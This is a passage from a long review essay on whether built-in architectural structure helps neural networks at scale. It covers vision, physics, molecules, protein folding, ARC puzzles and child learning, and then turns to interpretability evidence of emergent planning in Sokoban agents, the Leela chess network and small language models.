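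| Network | ImageNet, after 14 million pictures | ImageNet, after 300 million | Small tasks, after 14 million | Small tasks, after 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (convolutional) | 85.39% | 87.54% | 70.64% | 76.29% |
| Vision transformer | 85.30% | 88.55% | 72.72% | 77.63% |
| Mixer | 84.15% | 87.94% | 74.95% | 75.33% |
| NFNet (convolutional) | | 89.2% | | |

On ImageNet, the ResNet is narrowly ahead after training on 14 million pictures and last after training on 300 million, which fits the crossing pattern. But NFNet, a newer convolutional design, beats all the others at 300 million. The crossing therefore came partly from comparing a new transformer with an older convolutional network. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) made the same point with another modernised convolutional design, which competed well with the best vision transformers of the time.

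Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, extended the comparison to much more data by training NFNets on about 4 billion labelled pictures. Their best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet. Three leading vision transformers had scored between 90.2% and 90.45% after training on a similar collection with, by the researchers' estimate, at least as much computation. So the two kinds of network seem to reach similar accuracy and then stay close as data grows. If convolution's assumptions did serious harm, the NFNets should have fallen behind by 4 billion pictures.

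Smith and colleagues see this as support for Sutton's bitter lesson, since data and computation mattered much more than the choice of design. That's fair, but nobody needed to remove convolution, either here or in Sutton's own vision example.

The small tasks test transfer more closely. Goyal and Bengio expected structure to help most when a network must learn a new task from few examples. But after training on 14 million pictures, the ResNet did worst on these tasks and Mixer did best. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the networks differ in many other ways, including their training.

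Mixer and the vision transformer still have some built-in structure, because they apply the same operations to every square of a picture. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) tests networks without that structure. Every unit in the first layer receives the whole picture as one long list of pixels, so the network would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way.

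A plain network trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small photographs classified 58% of test pictures correctly. Adding altered copies of the training pictures and training for much longer raised this to 75%, while a small ResNet reached 93%. After pretraining on about 12 million other pictures, a plain network reached 94%. On ImageNet it reached only 43%, compared with 70% for the ResNet, although the ResNet used sharper pictures.

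More data therefore made up for the missing structure on the easier task but not on the harder one. The altered copies were also essential, since one pretrained network scored 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with them and 70% without them. Some of the copies were cropped or flipped, which teaches a network that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Convolution has that assumption built in, so using these copies moved part of an explicit constraint from the architecture into the data.

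In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) measured how well the activity of more than 600 vision networks predicts recordings from the brains of monkeys and people. With little pretraining, a convolutional network modelled on the visual system predicted the recordings far better than vision transformers did. As pretraining increased, the gap narrowed and some transformers overtook the convolutional network.

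*Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compares networks that classify cells in microscope images. Without pretraining, a convolutional network scored 88% and a vision transformer 87.8%. Pretraining helped both so much that a small pretrained convolutional network beat a larger one trained from scratch. When only a few thousand cell images are available, pretraining on millions of unrelated photographs may help more than a better-designed network.

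### Symmetry in the physics of solid objects

Physics offers constraints that are exactly true. If we rotate a scene, the forces in it rotate too. A network with this property built in is called equivariant, which we can write as

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the scene and g is a rotation. Suppose the force on a ball points east, (1, 0). If we turn the scene a quarter turn anticlockwise, an equivariant network has to predict a force pointing north, (0, 1). An ordinary network could predict any force until it learns how rotation affects the answer. Training it on randomly rotated copies of each scene, which is called data augmentation, can help.

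In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared two transformers that differed mainly in whether equivariance was built in. The data were 400,000 simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Each transformer received two snapshots of a scene and predicted the next one.

With a small set of scenes, the equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary transformer could go through the data thousands of times. We would expect this if built-in structure substitutes for data.

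The researchers then gave both networks practically unlimited data, and the equivariant one still had about half the loss of the other for the same amount of computation. The ratio hardly changed as they increased the computation a thousandfold, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. They fitted these curves to the lowest loss each network could reach with C operations:

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

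equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss, since 13^0.268 ≈ 2. Extrapolated, the curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the most used in the experiment, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves might be parallel. In this experiment, a true constraint saved computation even when data was no longer scarce.

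There are two reasons for caution. First, Brehmer and colleagues measured computation in operations rather than hours, and two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time. Their equivariant network was also harder to run efficiently. Second, both networks already had objects built in, so the experiment shows only what rotational symmetry adds to such a network. Both received information about which surfaces belonged to the same object, and both could move objects only as rigid wholes, a rule that had improved performance substantially in early trials.

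### Does the advantage grow for molecules?

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger result for molecules. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. All four pass information between atoms, but they differ in how much geometry is built in. The loss again fell as a power of computation, C^−γ, and γ was larger for the networks with more geometry, so their loss fell faster as computation increased. The last column of the table follows from γ.

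| Network | Built-in geometry | γ | Loss remaining after 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.142 | 52% |
| EGNN | Simple vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 45% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 31% |
| eSEN | More detailed shapes that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 16% |

If these trends continue, the unconstrained network will fall further behind with every increase in computation. This is the opposite of what Goyal and Bengio expected, and a worse result for unconstrained networks than the parallel curves that Brehmer and colleagues found.

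Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried the kind of soft preference that Wilson recommends, adding a penalty for wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule. The penalty left γ unchanged and made each example take about six times as much computation. They tested only one such penalty, but it didn't substitute for built-in symmetry here.

The large gap in γ may partly reflect a weak unconstrained baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable at larger sizes, and the unconstrained network they used instead got worse as they added layers. The four networks also differ in more than symmetry.

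In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) did get an ordinary transformer to work, using a two-stage training method borrowed from language models. It has a billion weights, and its input is little more than a list of atoms and their coordinates. They trained it on 4 million molecules from the same collection and compared it with a 6-million-weight version of eSEN. With equal computation and the same data, the transformer's accuracy was competitive. It also ran faster, because modern chips and software suit transformers well.

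The transformer had learned the symmetry almost perfectly. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it (similarity above 0.99, where 1 is exact). They also measured how attention from one atom to another varied with the distance r between them. It fell off roughly as 1/r² in the early layers, like the electrical force between two charges, and roughly as 1/r in later layers, like the charges' potential energy.

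To check that this wasn't a coincidence, Kreiman and colleagues invented energies that fell off as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴ and trained transformers on each. The attention patterns followed the true exponents, and matched them more closely with more data and larger networks. This is good evidence that the networks learned the structure of the problem. But the researchers didn't intervene on the attention patterns, so we don't know how much the predictions depend on them.

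Both results may be right, even though they seem to conflict. Kreiman and colleagues compared the two designs at a single budget, and a transformer could match the other design there but fall behind at larger budgets. Training both designs over the same wide range of budgets would show whether this happens. It would also help to measure the budgets in hours as well as operations, since the transformer's speed is an advantage for anyone with a limited budget.

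### Protein folding sheds its special parts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became famous for predicting these shapes from the sequence of amino acids, and its designers built in a great deal of knowledge about the problem:

- It looks up related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
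- It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates the entries in groups of three. If A is 5 units from B and B is 3 from C, then A can't be more than 8 from C.
- Its final stage has rotational symmetry built in.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped the equivariant design but kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from equivariance and trained on randomly rotated copies of the data instead.

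Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed nearly all the rest. SimpleFold consists of standard transformer layers, with no lookup of related proteins, no table of pairs and no built-in symmetry. It starts with the atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place. During training, the network sees positions part of the way between the two:

xₜ = t x + (1 − t) ε

Here x is the true position, ε is the random one, and t runs from 0 to 1. If an atom's true coordinate is 10 and its random one is 2, the atom is at 6 when t = 0.5. The network learns to predict the velocity, 10 − 2 = 8, that would move the atom to its true position.

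The largest version has 3 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues report that it is competitive with the best specialised models on standard tests. A version with 100 million weights achieves about 90% of its performance. These results appear to clearly favour general-purpose learning.

However, SimpleFold learned largely from the output of networks with the built-in structure it leaves out. Laboratories had determined only about 160,000 of the protein structures in its training data, and earlier models, including AlphaFold 2, had predicted the other 9 million or so. SimpleFold also uses ESM2, a separate model pretrained on protein sequences, which may have learned some of what the lookup of related proteins used to provide. And its designers kept a few constraints, such as letting atoms in some layers attend only to nearby parts of the chain.

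SimpleFold therefore shows that a network can make good predictions without the special parts once enough examples exist. Those parts may still have been necessary when there were only 160,000 examples. Training the same network on the laboratory structures alone would give some idea of how much its performance depends on earlier models.

### Balls that vanish behind screens

Infants know something about physics before they can talk. Psychologists test this by showing them possible and impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and either comes out or vanishes. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible one. Researchers can test a video network similarly, by measuring how far its predictions are from what happens next. The network passes if its error is larger for the impossible video, so random guessing would score 50%.

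PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, has objects built in. It receives each video frame with masks showing where every object is, turns each object into a separate vector, and predicts how the vectors will change. It passed tests of five concepts, including solidity and the persistence of hidden objects, and showed an effect after about 28 hours of simulated video. Similar networks without separate object vectors did much worse. At the time, this looked like strong support for Lake's view that learners need to start with some intuitive physics.

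In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta with no object slots or masks. V-JEPA learns by filling in hidden regions of ordinary videos. It predicts the vectors that another part of the system would produce for each region, rather than the pixels, so it can ignore details like the flicker of leaves.

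V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, but only 66% and 62% on two others. Versions trained on just a week of video still did better than chance. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that accept video, scored much closer to the 50% expected by chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics doesn't require "hardwired *core knowledge*".

I think networks can learn simple facts, such as the persistence of hidden objects, without built-in knowledge of objects. Their success depended on what they were trained to predict, which designers chose, but that choice contains nothing about objects. The evidence is much weaker for physics in general. V-JEPA did poorly when objects had to collide or block each other, and on IntPhys 2, a harder test that appeared later in 2025, most models scored about 50% while people were almost perfect.

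The scores of PLATO and V-JEPA aren't comparable, because the two networks were trained on different videos and tested differently. PLATO was also given objects that had already been picked out, an advantage no infant has. A fairer experiment would train both designs on the same natural videos, without picking out the objects for PLATO.

### Learning from a thousand puzzles

ARC-AGI is a good place to look at learning from scarce data. The leading systems rely on vast pretraining, but a few researchers have trained small networks on almost nothing but the thousand or so public puzzles.

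The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025. It has 7 million weights and repeatedly applies the same network to its own draft answer, correcting the draft each time. It solved about 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and many people credited the repetition.

The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* casts doubt on that explanation. An eight-layer transformer with no such repetition, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, got 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as the recursive model. The developer also argues that "7 million" is misleading, because the recursive model stores more than 100 million additional weights in a table with entries for individual puzzles.

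The developer then removed parts of the transformer to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Full version | 44% |
| Positions numbered along a single line | 24% |
| No separate vector for each puzzle | 24% |
| Trained on each puzzle separately | 20% |

The second row shows that removing a small amount of built-in structure lowered the score by almost half. If a network numbers the cells of a 30-by-30 grid in reading order, a cell's right-hand neighbour is one place away and the cell below it is 30 places away. The full version gives each cell several coordinates, so that neighbours in every direction are close. These coordinates are an explicit constraint about space, though a much weaker one than an object slot.

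The developer dislikes built-in biases and also wants to remove the rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles. Those copies encode the assumption that a rule about rings doesn't depend on their colour. The plain networks needed the same kind of help on photographs.

These networks also train on many more examples than there are puzzles. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the original training recipe takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each, or about 576 million examples. Nearly all of them are altered copies of a small number of puzzles, and the total is about 100 times what the ARC competition's time limit allows.

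Part of the practice comes from the test puzzles themselves. A 50-million-weight transformer from *arc tiny transformer models* solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after ordinary training alone. It solved 47.75% with test-time training and a choice among answers to 128 altered versions of each puzzle. Learning a new rule during the test is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence.

When data is this scarce, a few well-chosen assumptions help a great deal. Built-in assumptions also helped Camposampiero and colleagues' Attribute Invariant Networks when combinations were missing from the training data. But many of the assumptions that help are fairly general ones about space and symmetry, and more elaborate built-in structure hasn't yet shown a clear advantage over them.

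### What a child sees and hears

People usually cite children as evidence that learners can do a lot with little data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for language models trained on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

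Some of the gap comes from the way people usually train models. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the winning entries used an improved general-purpose transformer with no built-in grammar, and did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, though, and no model trained on so little text comes close to the leading models at programming or mathematics.

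Words are also only a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has estimated that about 10¹⁵ bytes reach a four-year-old's brain through the eyes, about 50 times the data in the text used to train the largest language models of 2024. Much of it is repetitive, because what a child sees often changes little from one second to the next. And blind children learn to talk, so vision can't fully explain why children need so few words.

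Lake had earlier called for more built-in knowledge, but in a 2024 paper he and Emin Orhan tested how much a general-purpose network can learn from a child's view of the world. They trained networks on 200 hours of video, recorded over two years by a camera on one child's head. If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, that is about 2% of what the child saw in that time. The researchers gave the networks no labels and no components designed specifically for objects or faces.

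On average, the best of these networks did about 70% as well on later recognition tasks as a strong network trained on ImageNet. They had learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects, and networks trained on video from two other children gave similar results. However, the networks trained on children's video were less sensitive to objects than those trained on ImageNet. Related networks that filled in hidden parts of a picture got the outlines and colours right but not the finer details.

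Physics seems harder to learn this way. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that training V-JEPA on video from children's head cameras didn't significantly improve its results on IntPhys 2. Young children have also spent thousands of hours dropping, pushing and chewing things, and the video doesn't capture that physical experience.

The standard reply to these comparisons is that a child doesn't start from nothing. Evolution has shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and newborns already prefer to look at faces. On this view, pretraining has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, so it's unfair to compare it with childhood alone.

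This reply is right, but evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. As the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019, the genome can't specify them one by one and has to contain compact rules for wiring the brain. Those rules are much more like an architecture and a learning method than a memory of everything our ancestors saw. They could still include specific knowledge about objects or faces, if it can be encoded compactly enough.

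Comparing word counts shows that children have something language models lack, but not whether it is an inherited bias, a body, or people who respond to what they say. Orhan and Lake's method is more informative, at least when a network succeeds. If a general-purpose network learns a category from a small sample of what one child saw, children don't need a special inherited mechanism to learn it, even if they have one. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the network may lack a bias that evolution gave children or may never have handled objects.

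## Does planning arise in networks that were given no planner?

A search procedure is also built-in structure, and designers can leave it out just as they can leave out convolution or object slots. AlphaGo's networks still played strong Go with the search switched off, but that result couldn't show whether they looked ahead or only recognised good moves. Researchers have since examined the insides of networks that have no planner and found detailed plans in networks that push boxes around a grid, look-ahead in a chess network, and a little planning in language models.

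### What counts as a plan

Good play is weak evidence of planning, because a chess player who has memorised an opening can play ten excellent moves without considering where any of them leads. Under a stricter standard, the network's internal activity must represent future steps before the network takes them, and changing that activity must change what the network does. Probes can test the first condition, and interventions can test the second.

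Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also require a network to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences before they count it as a planner. Without this requirement, a network that always settled on the first route it found, good or bad, would qualify.

A successful probe is not enough to show that a model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the number three places ahead, because it is always six more than the current one, but the model needs no plan to continue the sequence.

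### Pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. A careless move can therefore make a level impossible long before the player gets stuck.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play using only reward. A network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. It received no rules, no example solutions and no simulator for trying out moves.

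The main network's memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. Convolutional filters update each square's numbers from those of its neighbours. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Its memory carries over to the next move.

Guez and colleagues compared their network with ordinary networks and with three designs with built-in planning structure. I2A simulates future moves, ATreeC has the shape of a search tree, and VIN repeatedly passes estimates of value between neighbouring squares.

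| Network | Built-in planning structure | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, with a memory shaped like the board | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulated future moves | 21% | 84% |
| Network with a flat memory | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
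| VIN | Repeated value updates | 12% | 56% |

After a billion steps, all three planning designs performed worse than an ordinary convolutional network. The comparison may be a little unfair to them, since I2A had solved 90% of levels in its original tests, under somewhat different conditions, and VIN was designed to find paths through grids. In a simple navigation task of that kind, VIN solved 80% of the levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for the main network. After ten million steps, the main network was slightly ahead, at 99% to 97%. We would expect this pattern if the built-in planner reduces the experience needed at first but later hinders the network.

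The main network also did better with more time to compute. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it could process the same picture repeatedly, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A network that had only memorised good responses to familiar positions would gain little from extra time. The main network also handled levels with seven boxes after training on four, and its performance fell by only 3.5%.

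Search still helped with the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, whereas a tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours.

### Reading the route before the first push

Extra thinking time might help for reasons other than planning, so Bush and colleagues examined the activity of a network with the same design. For each square, they trained probes to predict from this activity the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. Each prediction is one of the four directions or "never".

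The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so they weren't working out the answers themselves. Letting a probe also read the neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network stores each step of its plan at the place in its memory that corresponds to that step's square on the board.

To watch the plans form, the researchers held the network still for five moves, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. This is the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but it consists of selected examples rather than a count of how often the network switches routes.

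The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of the same size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The box interventions worked less well in the first layer, where they succeeded in 56.2% of trials, compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

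Both abilities also appeared together during training. Over the first 50 million steps, versions of the network with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure in the weights of another network of this design. Its memory has 96 numbers for each square, and 59 of them hold routes. One, for example, is high on the squares from which the network will push a box to the right, and others do the same for the remaining directions. When the researchers stopped those 59 from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

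A simplified example shows how a route forms. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 6.

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets mark "push right" on square 1, where the box stands, and on square 5, next to the target.
2. Other filters extend the route by one square at each end. The mark on square 1 spreads forwards to square 2, and the mark on square 5 spreads backwards to square 4.
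3. Both ends reach square 3, and the route is complete.
4. If there is a wall on square 4, the network puts a negative value there instead. The same filters carry this value back along the corridor and erase the marks, so a route through another corridor can take over.

When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the slightly stronger signal wins. The shorter route usually wins because it connects to the target first. Bush and colleagues had noticed the same general pattern, which resembles searching from both ends along several routes at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar filters in four more networks they trained separately.

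Those filters contain part of the game's rules: where each push leads and that walls block it. Training on reward alone therefore produced a partial model of the game and a way of planning with it. This is a small counterexample to Sutton's remark that no system learns a model of the world and then plans with it. It doesn't contradict Khurram Javed's narrower version, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered itself, because the Sokoban plans are made of single steps between squares, and the designers supplied the squares when they gave the memory the shape of the board.

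Together with convolution, that memory probably made planning much easier to learn. Once the network has learned to extend a route by one square, it can do so anywhere on the board. The network with a flat memory had to learn this separately for each position. It solved only 74% of the levels and gained nothing from extra time. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no such memory but is also convolutional.

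Because the procedure is local, it also works on larger boards with a small adjustment. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues made the route-extending filters 1.4 times as strong, which keeps the signal from fading over long distances.

### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban is simple enough that one procedure can solve most levels, but chess is a harder case. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a leading chess engine that combines a network with a search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search procedure. The network is a transformer that takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. It handles the 64 squares as a language model handles words, so researchers can examine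 the activity for each square.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Without the rook move, White just loses a knight. If the chess network Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its internal activity at h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They then replaced Leela's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activity on the square of White's second move had an unusually large effect in the middle-to-late layers, enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The same change on the most important unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%.

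They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.

A probe could identify the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

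These results are convincing for the positions tested, but Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely. Each puzzle has one best line, and Leela had solved them all. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first piece just moved to, usually to capture it. The effects were weaker in the rest. The study also followed one line of play at a time, so it couldn't show whether Leela compares several lines, as search requires.

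Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for both longer lines of play and comparisons. He found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting the opponent's moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth. A probe's accuracy at that depth was low, but better than on an untrained network.

To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the activity for a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. But different attention heads mattered for different kinds of position, and the head that Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The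 Sokoban evidence is better on this point because researchers can follow the procedure step by step in the weights.

### Solutions lost in the last layers

Even when Leela's look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Many of these puzzles were checkmates in two.

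The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The squares of future moves still mattered, and a probe identified the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. These puzzles differed in the style of their solutions. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. The later layers gave more weight to safety, such as protecting the king, and less to attack.

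Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before.

This shows that the network's preference for safe moves was blocking many correct ones, but the network may have worked out fewer than 71.7% of the solutions by looking ahead. With the change, it also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making the network favor riskier moves would help with some puzzles even if it hadn't looked ahead.

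When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the lost puzzles, the search put an average of 93% of its effort into the correct move, so the caution doesn't come from a badly chosen training goal. The network had apparently learned from ordinary games that giving away pieces is usually a mistake, and applied that rule in rare positions where it is wrong. Like the networks that recognise hospitals, it uses a shortcut, but it also has a better method, which the shortcut sometimes overrides.

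### Search engines as teachers

Leela's network contains no search procedure, but its training data came from one. The version in these studies was trained to predict, for each position, what share of its search an earlier version of Leela had devoted to each move.

Anian Ruoss and colleagues took this approach further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They used Stockfish 16, a powerful chess engine, to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave them 15 billion data points. They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. "Amortized" means that the search is done once, for training, instead of at every move. The best network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games without searching during play, which is grandmaster level.

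The network must generalise, because almost every chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It still falls short of Stockfish, and its rating doesn't show how it chooses moves. Jenner and colleagues thought it might look ahead internally, since it resembles Leela in design and strength. Applying their tests to it would be a good way to check whether it does.

Stockfish's evaluations contain the results of a search but not its steps, so a network that looks ahead has to learn its own method. But having a search result for every position gives the network far more guidance than a reward for finishing a level. The structure missing from the network was used to produce its training data, as with SimpleFold, which learned from the output of more specialised networks. The Sokoban networks are therefore much better evidence that planning can arise without a planner at any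 stage of the process.

### Choosing a word before reaching it

A language model's basic training only rewards it for predicting the next word. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. In an example described by Hanna and Ameisen, the first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" was present before the model reached that word. When the researchers changed this activity, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

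Hanna and Ameisen proposed a two-part test for planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that suit it. The second condition is stricter because a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

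One study tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "a" or "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

Inside the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a word the model had not yet written, such as "accountant". A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for one concept. These features activated others that favour "an", and switching off the features for the later word made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the later word's features five times as strong considerably raised the probability of "an". The same changes hardly affected sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the default and requires no planning.

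The smaller models sometimes failed to plan even when they could calculate the answer. In a problem where five dogs become one, they wrote "there are 1 dog". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights had some of the right features, but fewer of these were active when the models failed.

Choosing "an" before "accountant" requires looking only one word ahead, so it is a very weak test of planning. Rhyming couplets require more planning, and the results there were mostly negative. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it needed from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with another, it used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. But the words it wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. It seems to have written most of the line first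 and then found a word that fitted.

In a few couplets, features for a specific word appeared shortly before the word itself, such as features for "night" just before "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like these while a model was writing a story, larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around the word. Even so, the model with 14 billion weights seldom planned more than a few words ahead.

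Both kinds of planning improved as models got larger, and forward planning improved first. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after easier methods no longer improve their text predictions. Models also don't have to continue from their own planning mistakes during pretraining. If a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway.

The study covers one family of fairly small models, and much stronger ones have come out since. Claude 3.5 Haiku already seemed to plan its couplets further ahead than the Qwen models did. Larger models probably plan more, given the trend with size, but the trend doesn't show how far ahead they can plan without writing anything down.

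### What a capable agent must contain

All these studies look for a plan in a particular network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead proved that any agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the current state. An action may have uncertain results, but their probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal of up to n sequential steps, possibly with a choice between alternatives, and always responds to the same situation in the same way. The agent needn't be perfect: if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

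To see why such an agent must contain a model, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this offers the agent a choice of two ways to succeed:

- Press the red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open more than k times.

When k is 6, the second option has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect agent presses blue. When k is 7, the first option has a 62% chance, so the agent presses red. From this switch alone, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. By repeating this for other actions and results, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's choices.

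An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong place, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the lever and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals with 100 steps, and 0.007 if it can handle 10,000. So the guarantee is fairly loose unless the agent can pursue very long goals. The theorem gives no guarantee for agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues proved that such agents don't need a model.

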